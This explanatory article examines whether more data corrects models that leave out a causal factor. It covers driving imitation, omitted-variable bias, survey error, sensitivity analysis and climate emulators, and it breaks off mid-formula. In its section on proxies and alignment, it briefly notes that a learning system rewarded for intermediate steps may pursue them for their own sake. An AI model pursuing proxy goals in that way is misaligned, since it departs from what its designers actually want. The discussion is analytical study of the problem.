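# Whether more data can correct a learned model whose objective omits a causal factor

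## How a causal factor can be missing from what a model is trained to do

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that score well on a set of examples. A model can score very well and still leave out something that causes the outcome people care about: a variable nobody recorded, a physical mechanism, a value that the score ignores, or the effect of the model's own output on the world. More examples fix only some of these models, depending on how the cause was left out and what the new examples contain.

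### A car that brakes for its own brake light

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's actions, given what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can fail, using two driving models with identical architecture. Model A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Both models reproduce the driver's recorded actions with little error, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A fails because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on, and when the model is driving, no human presses the brake to turn the light on.

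The example is illustrative, but the same paper reproduces the pattern in simulated control tasks and video games. Driving researchers still struggle with it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can reach competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions.

What model A learned depended partly on its *objective*, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, including the target the model is scored against. Here, training minimises the average mismatch between the model's action and the driver's. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write such an objective as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the target, f the model, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and E the average over the distribution the data come from.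 The *training data* are the recorded frames. The *model class* is the set of all functions that some setting of the parameters can produce. It includes a function that responds to pedestrians and one that responds to the light.

If both functions fit almost equally well, the objective barely distinguishes between them. Which one the model learns then depends on the learner's inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on one well-fitting solution over another. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with about the same score. They found that changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number set at the start of training, can produce models that rely on different shortcuts. Testing on held-back frames does not reveal the difference, since those frames come from the same source as the training frames.

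The preference is not pure chance, however. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error along any one pattern in the data shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate, and λ is larger for patterns the network picks up easily. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derived the consequences for linear networks when one feature dominates most of the examples, as in a collection of bird photographs where 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. The dominant feature has a larger λ, so the network learns it sooner, and it also keeps a larger influence after training. Their derivation assumes a practically unlimited number of samples, so adding photographs in the same proportions would not change the preference.

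Changing a network's design can change which feature it relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports on networks trained on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two. Replacing its activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each artificial neuron) could shift that reliance towards either the digit or the photograph, but it did not eliminate shortcuts.

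### Causes, correlates and interventions

A cause of an outcome is something whose value, if changed from outside, would change the outcome. A correlate only moves along with it. In the braking case the arrows, each running from cause to effect, look like this:

```
hazard ahead ──► driver brakes ──► brake light comes on
     │
     └─────────► driver is still braking a moment later
```

The light does not cause the later braking. The two are correlated because the hazard leads to both. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard as a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables move together. De Haan and colleagues define the confounder more broadly, as everything the driver saw and did at the previous moment. On either account, the light is a *spurious feature*, an input that predicts the target in training but does not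 cause it, and stops predicting it when conditions change, which happens here as soon as the model takes over the pedal.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with an espresso machine. The reading x on a working gauge is a good guide to the pressure y in the boiler, so p(y | x) differs from p(y). If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change, so p(y | do(x)) = p(y), where "do" marks an imposed value. Similarly, if a randomly flipped switch controlled the dashboard light, the light would not affect the driver's braking.

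A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Kaddour and colleagues stress that when a causal effect is not identifiable, no amount of data will isolate it. This limit depends on the kind of data, so an afternoon with the switch could answer a question that years of recordings without it leave open.

Ordinary driving footage does have some *overlap*, meaning cases where one of two usually linked factors is present without the other. Each time the driver begins to brake, the pedestrian is briefly visible while the light is still off. Such frames are rare, so getting all of them wrong may barely lower a model's average score.

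### Four ways a cause goes missing

An *omitted factor* is a cause of the outcome of interest that is missing from the model's inputs, target or assumed structure, or that training does not reward the model for using. A factor can be omitted in four main ways.

Sometimes a causal factor is missing because nobody recorded it. *Coffee consumption and overall and cause-specific mortality*, a large study of Norwegian women, found that those who drank more than six cups of coffee a day died at a higher rate than others. The link was absent among non-smokers, and the researchers attributed the higher rate to leftover confounding by smoking. They could check this because they had asked about smoking. If the questionnaire had left it out, a larger sample would only have made the misleading link look more certain.

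A cause can also be recorded in the data but always vary together with another factor. Suppose a gardener waters and fertilises the tomatoes on the same days and records both in a diary. The tomatoes thrive, but nobody can tell from the diary which of the two was responsible, however many summers it covers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem in text, where questions about work tend to get formal answers. They note that two factors cannot be separated if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, separating them is possible in principle but takes a lot of data. The brake light example is of this kind, because the pedestrian was visible in the images.

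In other cases the inputs are complete but the target omits a causal factor. For example, a courier company that ranks its drivers by parcels delivered per hour ignores breakages. Parcels per hour is a *proxy*, a measurable target used in place of the quantity people care about. Another year of delivery records would give a more precise measure of the same proxy. People sometimes have good reasons for using proxies. As *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains, designers often reward a learning system for useful intermediate steps because learning from the final result alone is slow. The system may then pursue those steps for their own sake.

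Finally, training may ignore the model's own effect on outcomes. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic builds up. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses this example of a self-negating forecast and observes that machine learning is usually formulated as if predictions did not affect the source of the data. However, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that past traffic data are so plentiful that a model could probably learn realistic travel times from them, provided it accounts for the properties of the alternative road and the nature of the blockage on the main one.

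Real cases often combine these routes. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have stood in for things the doctors knew but the photographs didn't show. It would also be absent in use, when the classifier is supposed to help the doctor reach a judgement. The most accurate model for the training photographs had to use the ink, so removing the ink would lower the measured accuracy. When a pipeline is merely underspecified, by contrast, the model class already contains an equally accurate model that doesn't use the shortcut, and the problem is getting training to produce it.

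### What "more data" can mean

Six kinds of repair are available, and the driving case gives an example of each.

| Repair | What changes | In the driving case |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same data | The number of samples; the source and the recorded variables stay as they were | More hours of the same drivers, seen through the same camera |
| New measurements | The list of recorded variables | A radar signal for pedestrians whom the camera misses in the dark |
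| Targeted data | The conditions, chosen so that a cause varies separately from what usually accompanies it | The driver's responses while a switch turns the light on and off at random |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters of an already trained model, through further training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset | Extra training on clips in which braking begins |
| A changed objective | The quantity that training maximises or minimises | A penalty whenever the predicted braking changes with the light alone |
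| A changed structure | The functions the model can express, or the inputs that reach each part of it | No dashboard in the image |

"More data" can mean more of the same data, new measurements, or targeted data, and these have different effects. More of the same data reduces sampling error. It also adds more of the rare cases in which factors that usually vary together vary separately, if the source produces any. It cannot add a variable that was not recorded or change what the target measures.

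New measurements supply the missing variable, but de Haan and colleagues' central finding is that imitators given more information can perform worse. The dashboard in their driving example was extra information of this kind. Targeted data directly address the problem of factors that vary together, but they take more work to collect because somebody has to arrange the conditions. In driving, nobody would want to put a person in some of the informative conditions.

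Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it is a way of using data and doesn't specify what the data contain. Further training on clips in which the light reliably follows the brake would teach the model the same thing again.

Changing a model's structure may reduce its reliance on a shortcut without new data. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes some models' tendency to "drive by inertia" to designs that give the planning part of the system direct access to the car's own motion. It proposes separating that information from the view of the road, and reports much less reliance on the shortcut on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also improved their models by changing the architecture, but they conclude that such changes have inherent limits and call for targeted interventions during data collection. These positions are compatible,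 because a designer can block an input already known to be spurious, but otherwise needs data in which the candidate causes do not always occur together.

### When the wanted quantity is not in the data

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Omitted factors are a particular problem there because the thing to be learned usually can't be observed. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes two tasks. One is to predict observations, such as the label on an image or a driver's next action. The other is to infer a quantity that never appears in the data, such as what a scientific theory should say, what a new policy would bring about, or what a person values. Machine learning is very good at the first task, but success there guarantees little about the second, especially when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no parameter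 setting matches the process that produced the data.

Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model has too little data and mistakes noise for a pattern. Misspecification error can persist with plenty of data, because the best-fitting parameters differ from one situation to another. He notes that more data does lead to the true parameters when the model is well specified, given some technical conditions.

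His example is a model of which drinks people buy. It contains a variable labelled "utility", meant to measure how much each shopper likes each drink. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. Training may then attribute the preference to another variable that correlates with the weather. It may also treat tastes as more uncertain than they are, or pull the estimated utilities closer together so that noise can account for the choices. In each case, the model can still predict purchases quite well even though the variable labelled "utility" misrepresents what shoppers want.

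A reader's comment beneath the essay objects that a sufficiently capable system would, like a scientist, try other kinds of model until one fitted. That is a fair answer when the model has the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. It is less convincing when temperature is missing, because the recorded columns may not be enough to work it out, however they are combined. A good scientist would look up the weather, which would add a new measurement to the data.

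*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. In its example, doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard method may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though the doctors may have been right every time. As long as nothing else in the records tracks blood pressure, a model that sees only those records can match at most 75% of the choices, however many patients they cover. The data fit both explanations, so choosing between them depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues trust the doctors, and they calculate how little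 hidden information would be enough to make the decisions look optimal. Their method can signal that something may be missing, but it can't recover what it was.

The same gap exists in the training of chatbots. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to score the outputs of another model. To provide these judgements, people choose between two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the usual assumption that the probability of choosing y equals σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the person's unseen reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change their difference, so it doesn't change the probability of either choice. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind therefore can't determine the absolute level of reward for each prompt. They can determine the differences, but only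 under certain assumptions, including that no unrecorded trait of the people judging affects both what they ask and what they prefer.

The effect of an action cannot be observed directly. For example, a patient who receives one treatment does not also receive the other, so half of the comparison is always missing. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by whether it predicts well across many situations, including those that an intervention would create. He admits that it is unclear how to train for this, since the data usually contain only the situations that occurred.

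## What a model converges to with unlimited data

More of the same data reduces sampling error, but any error that remains with unlimited data has another source. For simple models, statisticians can calculate this remaining error exactly and then check which kinds of new data would remove it.

### A slope that settles on the wrong number

Suppose an agronomist wants to know how much fertiliser raises crop yields. She has records from many farms showing the fertiliser applied, x, and the yield, y. Soil quality, z, also affects the yield, but nobody measured it. Let each variable stand for a deviation from its average, in units that give x and z a variance of 1. The yields come from

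y = 2x + 3z + noise

where the noise also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x and z. If someone sets x one unit higher and leaves everything else alone, y rises by 2. Farmers with better soil tend to use slightly more fertiliser, so x and z have a correlation of 0.1.

The agronomist fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the slope that minimises the average squared error. With unlimited data that slope equals Cov(x, y)/Var(x), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two variables move together and the variance, Var, measures how widely one of them is spread. Putting the true equation in place of y gives

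slope → 2 + 3 × Cov(x, z)/Var(x) = 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3

The extra 0.3 is *omitted-variable bias*. Farms that use one more unit of fertiliser have soil quality 0.1 higher on average, and each unit of soil quality adds 3 to the yield, so the fitted slope for fertiliser includes an extra 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Researchers who cannot measure z often reason informally about the signs of these two links, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes. Here both are positive, so the fitted slope must be too high.

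The problem is easy to miss in a small sample. The fitted line leaves a residual variance of 9.91, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(9.91/n) on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of farms. With 100 farms, a typical interval runs from 1.68 to 2.92, which includes the true effect of 2. Once n is a little over 420, a typical interval excludes the true effect, and more of the same data makes the agronomist more confident in a wrong estimate. With 10,000 farms, the interval runs from 2.24 to 2.36.

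### Three ways to recover the effect

The most direct fix is to measure the soil. If the agronomist fits y to x and z together, the slope for x tends to 2, and the estimate is more precise because soil no longer adds to the unexplained variation. But if her soil test contains as much random error as real variation in soil quality, the slope tends to about 2.15, so half of the bias remains however many farms she tests.

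She could instead decide by lottery how much fertiliser each farm uses. The amount is then unrelated to the soil, so the covariance of x and z is zero and the slope converges to 2 even though nobody has measured z. Soil still makes yields vary, so the interval is wide. If fertiliser works better on good soil than on poor soil, the lottery gives the average effect across the participating farms, which may differ from the effect elsewhere.

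A lottery over fertiliser may be impractical, but the agronomist may be able to find something that shifts fertiliser use and is unrelated to the soil. Suppose a supplier posted discount vouchers to farms picked at random. The voucher, w, is an *instrumental variable* because it changes x, is unrelated to the other causes of y, and affects y only through x. So Cov(w, y) = 2 × Cov(w, x), and dividing the first covariance by the second gives 2. Philip Wright used this method in a 1928 book to study the market for butter. Rainfall affects how much grass grows, and therefore how much butter dairies produce, but it has little to do with how much butter people want. Price changes caused by rainfall could therefore show how buyers respond to price.

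The table gives typical 95% intervals, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the voucher and fertiliser use.

| Data | Slope tends to | Interval, 100 farms | Interval, 10,000 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser and yield only | 2.3 | 1.68 to 2.92 | 2.24 to 2.36 |
| Soil quality recorded as well | 2 | 1.80 to 2.20 | 1.98 to 2.02 |
| Fertiliser set by lottery, soil unrecorded | 2 | 1.38 to 2.62 | 1.94 to 2.06 |
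| Voucher recorded, soil unrecorded | 2 | 0.76 to 3.24 | 1.88 to 2.12 |

The voucher gives the least precise estimate and relies on the strongest assumption. Some farmers might spend the money they saved on better seed, which would also raise yields. If this direct effect is only 0.05 and the voucher's correlation with fertiliser use is 0.1, the ratio of covariances tends to 2.5, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected slope. In a linear model with one instrument, the data cannot be used to test whether the voucher has such a direct effect.

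### The closest model available

The slope of 2.3 illustrates a general result. Many training procedures maximise likelihood, which means they choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Least squares does the same when the noise is normally distributed. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, Halbert White (1982) showed that, under certain technical conditions, even a misspecified model's fitted parameters converge to the values that bring the model closest to the true process in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

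If g is the true probability density and f the model's, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = E[log(g(X)/f(X))]

where the average E is over data drawn from g. It equals zero when the two densities match and is positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, sketches why this quantity matters. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of a model with parameter θ tends to E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ). The first term does not involve θ, so the parameter that maximises the likelihood is the one that minimises the divergence.

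The closest model depends on where the observed data lie, because the average is taken over those data. Suppose a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x², with a little noise of constant size. If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than about 0.17 in that range. At x = 3 it gives 2.83, when the true value is 9. If the x values lie between 2 and 3 instead, the best slope is 5, and if they lie between −1 and 1, it is 0. Each line is the correct limit for its own data, and the slopes differ because the curve has no single slope.

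More data does correct overfitting, which is a different problem. A polynomial of degree four can pass exactly through any five noisy points on the curve and swing far from the curve between them. With 5,000 points, the same polynomial would be close to x², which is one of the functions it can express. The straight line cannot express x², so extra points between 0 and 1 only bring its slope closer to 1.

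A larger model, such as a quadratic or a neural network, can fit the curve that a straight line misses. It can learn the curve's shape only where there are data, so anyone who needs predictions at x = 3 should still collect data there. A larger model would not help in the farm example. If all the variables are normally distributed, the best possible prediction of yield from fertiliser alone is 2.3x, with a mean squared error of 9.91. With enough data, a billion-parameter network given only fertiliser as input would learn the same line.

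White also derived tests for misspecification. Such tests can detect a line fitted to a curved relationship, but they cannot detect the missing soil variable, because a line with slope 2.3 and a residual variance of 9.91 matches the joint distribution of fertiliser and yield exactly. The divergence is therefore zero. Although the model describes the records correctly, it mispredicts what would happen if someone changed the fertiliser.

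### Identical records, different effects

Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of recorded data. For example, if soil had no influence on the farms' yield and yield were 2.3x plus more noise, the records of fertiliser and yield would look the same, but an extra unit of fertiliser would raise the yield by 2.3 instead of 2.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a starker example with a medical treatment. In their first model, one fair coin decides whether a patient receives the treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. Their second model has four equally common types of patient:

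| Type | Receives treatment in the records | Recovers in the records | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If nobody records the types, the two models produce identical data, in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. If doctors gave everyone the treatment, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second. The difference comes from type B patients, who are the only ones the treatment would help but never receive it in the data.

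The records do put limits on the answer. A quarter of all patients received the treatment and recovered, so at least a quarter would recover if everyone received it. Another quarter received it and did not recover, so at most three quarters would recover. Data on more patients from the same hospitals would make the estimates of these limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together.

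Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is the normal case. They use three levels of causal knowledge set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what people observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that complete knowledge of a lower level almost never settles every question at a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and intervention there are no exceptions. For every causal model, another one produces the same observations but a different effect for some intervention.

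Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out causal inference from observations. It applies when the data are used without further assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the same point about observational data and adds that researchers overcome this limit by assuming that only some causal models are possible.

In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks beneficial because doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this invented population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients but harms the others.

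Suppose the records include blood pressure, and the analyst knows that nothing else linked to survival influences who gets the drug. She can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group and weight the groups by their size. This gives the correct figures of 25% and 40% without an experiment. It works because each group contains both treated and untreated patients. For example, a tenth of the patients without high blood pressure took the drug. But the analyst had to know from outside the data that doctors chose whom to treat by blood pressure. A similar difficulty arises with reward models when people's judgements depend on something that nobody recorded.

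The amount of data matters a great deal when two causal models are nearly, but not exactly, equivalent. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) gives the example of a drug that either lengthens or shortens life by one unit per unit of daily dose. If doses vary far less than everything else that affects lifespan, the two possibilities produce almost the same records, though they call for opposite policies. Unlimited records would reveal the difference. A trial that spread the doses ten times as widely would need about a hundredth as many patients to detect it.

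### When leaving a factor out does no harm

Omitted-variable bias disappears when the omitted factor is unrelated to the recorded inputs. If farmers chose their fertiliser without regard to soil, the slope would tend to 2 even if soil were not recorded. The omission would still reduce precision, as it does in the lottery.

An omission is also harmless when the model is used only to predict under unchanged conditions. A grain merchant who needs to forecast harvests should use the slope of 2.3, which gives a mean squared error of 9.91 on new farms of the same kind, compared with 10 for the causal slope of 2. The causal slope does slightly worse because it leaves out the information that fertiliser use gives about the soil.

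The merchant's slope keeps its advantage only as long as farmers keep choosing fertiliser in the same way. If a lottery sets the amounts, its error rises to 10.09. If a subsidy sends more fertiliser to poor soils and the correlation becomes −0.1, its error rises to 10.27. The causal slope gives an error of 10 in all these conditions. The differences are small here because the correlation is weak, but they grow with its square.

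### A quarter of a million answers worth fewer than ten

Even a simple count can be wrong when an unrecorded factor affects who ends up in the data. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 a wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, the Census survey by 14 and the Axios-Ipsos panel by 4.2.

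The small panel's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it. In April its estimate was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The official counts also have errors, so Bradley and colleagues tested how their results would change if those counts were off by 5% or 10%.

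The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the authors, calls this the *big data paradox*: when a sample is biased, a larger one makes people more confident in the wrong answer. His formula for the error of a survey average is

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents and σ the standard deviation of the answer across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between having an answer in the survey and what that answer is. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. In a population of about 255 million adults, a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to put a survey of 250,000 people off by 17 points.

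Recruiting more people would reduce the error if ρ stayed fixed, but ρ usually changes. If a survey doubles its sample by doubling every group's response rate, ρ grows by a factor of about √2, which cancels the gain.

Education explains part of the Facebook survey's error. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and the survey under-represented them by nearly 20 points without correcting for it. The Census survey did correct for education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high, so the people who answered must also have differed in some other way from those who did not.

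The Facebook survey's organisers meant it for comparisons across places and times, and had warned against relying on single estimates. But its error grew during the spring, which distorted the trend as well. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March, though much better in May. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same paradox in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents gave a less accurate vaccination rate than one with 2,700.

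### Models with equal scores

Training can be underspecified even when the sample is representative and includes every relevant variable. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference.

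A transmission rate (β) of 0.3 a day with an infectious period (D) of 10 days gives the same early growth rate, 0.2 a day, as β = 0.7 with D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated the data from the epidemic model itself, so its form was exactly right, but the forecast still depended on the arbitrary value from which the search for D began. Counts from later in the epidemic would help, as would a separate study of how long patients stay infectious, but more precise counts from the same early weeks would not.

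D'Amour and colleagues had to look for this ambiguity in neural networks by experiment. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds, then ran *stress tests*, which are evaluations on inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but varied more on heavily pixelated versions, averaging 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

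A repeat of the test used a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. More data and a larger model raised the average on pixelated photographs to 55.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.8 points, which was still about eight times the standard deviation on ordinary photographs.

The same thing happened with much simpler models in genetics. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a score that predicts a medical trait can use any one variant from a cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

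One remedy is to choose between equally accurate models with stress tests, or with targeted data from the conditions in which people will use them. Another is to add knowledge that the training examples lack. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) takes the second approach. It uses clinicians' experience to help guide a prostate cancer model and studies the effect at different degrees of underspecification.

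### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Sometimes nobody can measure the missing factor, run an experiment or find an instrument. Researchers can then calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn their result, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a widely used version for linear regression. It describes a confounder's strength with two shares. R²ₓ is the share of the variation in x that the confounder explains, and R²ᵧ is the share it explains of the variation in y that remains after fitting x. The size of the bias is then

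|bias| = s × √(R²ᵧ × R²ₓ/(1 − R²ₓ))

where s is the standard deviation of the leftover variation in y divided by the standard deviation of x. On the farms, s is 3.15 and soil quality explains 1% of the variation in fertiliser use and 90% of the leftover variation in yield, which gives the bias of 0.3. The agronomist does not know these shares, but she can try different values and see what they would imply.

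She can also report a *robustness value*, the smallest share of both x and y that a confounder would have to explain to move the estimate to a chosen number. A confounder would have to explain 51% of both to bring the slope from 2.3 down to zero, but only 9% to bring it down to 2. The agronomist can therefore be fairly confident that fertiliser raises yields, but much less confident about the size of the effect.

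Robustness values in real studies can be far lower. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calculates one for an estimated negative effect of minimum wages in 2007. A confounder could not make the result statistically insignificant if it explained less than 4.38% of the leftover variation in both the odds of treatment and the change in the outcome. If the confounder explained all the leftover variation in the change in the outcome, the limit for the odds of treatment would be 0.2%.

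Whether 4.38% is reassuring depends on how strongly a missing variable might influence the result. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel company Booking.com, describes a common way to judge this, which is to work out what would happen if the missing variable were as strong as one of the measured ones. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) made this comparison and found that one recorded feature's influence was well above the robustness value, so a hidden confounder that strong was plausible. Such a confounder might still have caused little bias, because the feature's effects on treatment and outcome were less closely aligned than the robustness value assumed.

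The benchmarks are also open to dispute, because people can define "as strong as" in several ways that lead to different verdicts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) proposes formal criteria for choosing between the definitions, and points out that data alone cannot refute even the assumption of no omitted-variable bias. The records of fertiliser and yield are compatible with soil quality explaining either 1% or 20% of the variation in fertiliser use, though someone who knows how farmers buy fertiliser might be able to say which is right.

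## Causes that never vary separately in the training data: climate emulators and protein models

When two recorded causes always vary together, like the gardener's watering and fertilising, models can divide the effect between them in different ways and fit the data equally well. Climate researchers ran into this problem with a model of the atmosphere and largely solved it by generating data in which the two causes varied independently. Models that predict how drugs attach to proteins have a similar problem, but suitable data are much harder to produce.

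### Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide

A climate emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a physics-based climate simulator using a small fraction of the computing power. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process through years of simulated weather. Its training objective rewards agreement with SHiELD, a physics-based simulator developed at a US government laboratory. ACE's inputs include sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide (CO2) concentration.

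These two inputs affect the atmosphere differently. Sea surface temperature largely determines air temperature near the ground. Extra CO2 cools the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, within weeks. But it warms the air near the ground mostly by heating the ocean first, which takes years.

Earlier versions of ACE were trained on data in which CO2 and ocean temperature rose together. One version, ACE2-SHiELD, was trained on simulations of the years 1940 to 2020, when the ocean warmed as CO2 rose. Another, *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024), was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the 1997 CO2 level, where more CO2 always came with a warmer ocean. ACE2-SOM did well on the usual kind of test, accurately reproducing a settled climate at three times the 1997 level, which was not in its training data.

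The problem appeared when researchers changed one input without the other. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, report three such tests. In the mildest, they gave ACE2-SHiELD the observed ocean temperatures from 1979 onwards but held CO2 at its 1979 level. The air near the surface should have gone on warming with the ocean. It warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, which was too little, because the emulator gave CO2 too much weight and the ocean too little. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1°C.)

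The second test raised sea surface temperatures by 4 K everywhere and kept CO2 at its historical values. ACE2-SHiELD predicted only slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land.

The third test quadrupled CO2 overnight. ACE2-SOM calculates its ocean temperature with a simple physical formula, in which a layer of water of depth h warms at the rate

dT/dt = (F + Q)/(ρCh)

where F is the net heat entering from the air, Q the heat that currents bring, ρ the density of water and C its heat capacity. An extra 4 watts per square metre would warm a layer 50 metres deep by about 0.6 K in the first year, so the ocean responds slowly. The learned part of the emulator had no such brake. Its lower atmosphere reached the state of a fully warmed climate in roughly 90 days, and its stratosphere finished adjusting in under 15 days, compared with about 60 in SHiELD.

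### One wrong division, two opposite errors

A single mistake can produce too little warming in one test and too much in another. Suppose the air temperature in some region changes by s + 0.1c, where s is the warming of the ocean in kelvins and c is the number of times CO2 has doubled. Suppose also that in the training data the ocean always warms by 3 K per doubling. The table compares this true rule with two others. The numbers are invented.

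| Rule for air temperature | Training data: ocean 3 K warmer, CO2 doubled | Ocean 4 K warmer, CO2 unchanged | CO2 quadrupled, ocean not yet warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + 0.1c (true) | 3.1 K | 4.0 K | 0.2 K |
| 0.5s + 1.6c | 3.1 K | 2.0 K | 3.2 K |
| −0.1s + 3.4c | 3.1 K | −0.4 K | 6.8 K |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly. The second gives the ocean half its proper weight, so it predicts too little warming when only the ocean changes and far too much when only CO2 changes. The third predicts cooling when the ocean warms, as ACE2-SHiELD did over land.

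In real training data, ocean temperature also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to CO2, so more of the same data would help, but slowly. In a linear regression, a correlation of r between two inputs multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so an analyst needs about 50 times as much data to reach the precision that uncorrelated inputs would give. A neural network has the same shortage of informative cases, and its inductive bias has more influence on how it divides the effect between the inputs.

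### Redrawing carbon dioxide every 30 days

Clark and colleagues went back to SHiELD and ran nine new simulations, each five years long. They raised the temperature of the sea surface by 1 K a year, on top of the ordinary seasons. Every 30 days they also reset CO2 to

X = 2ⁿ X₀

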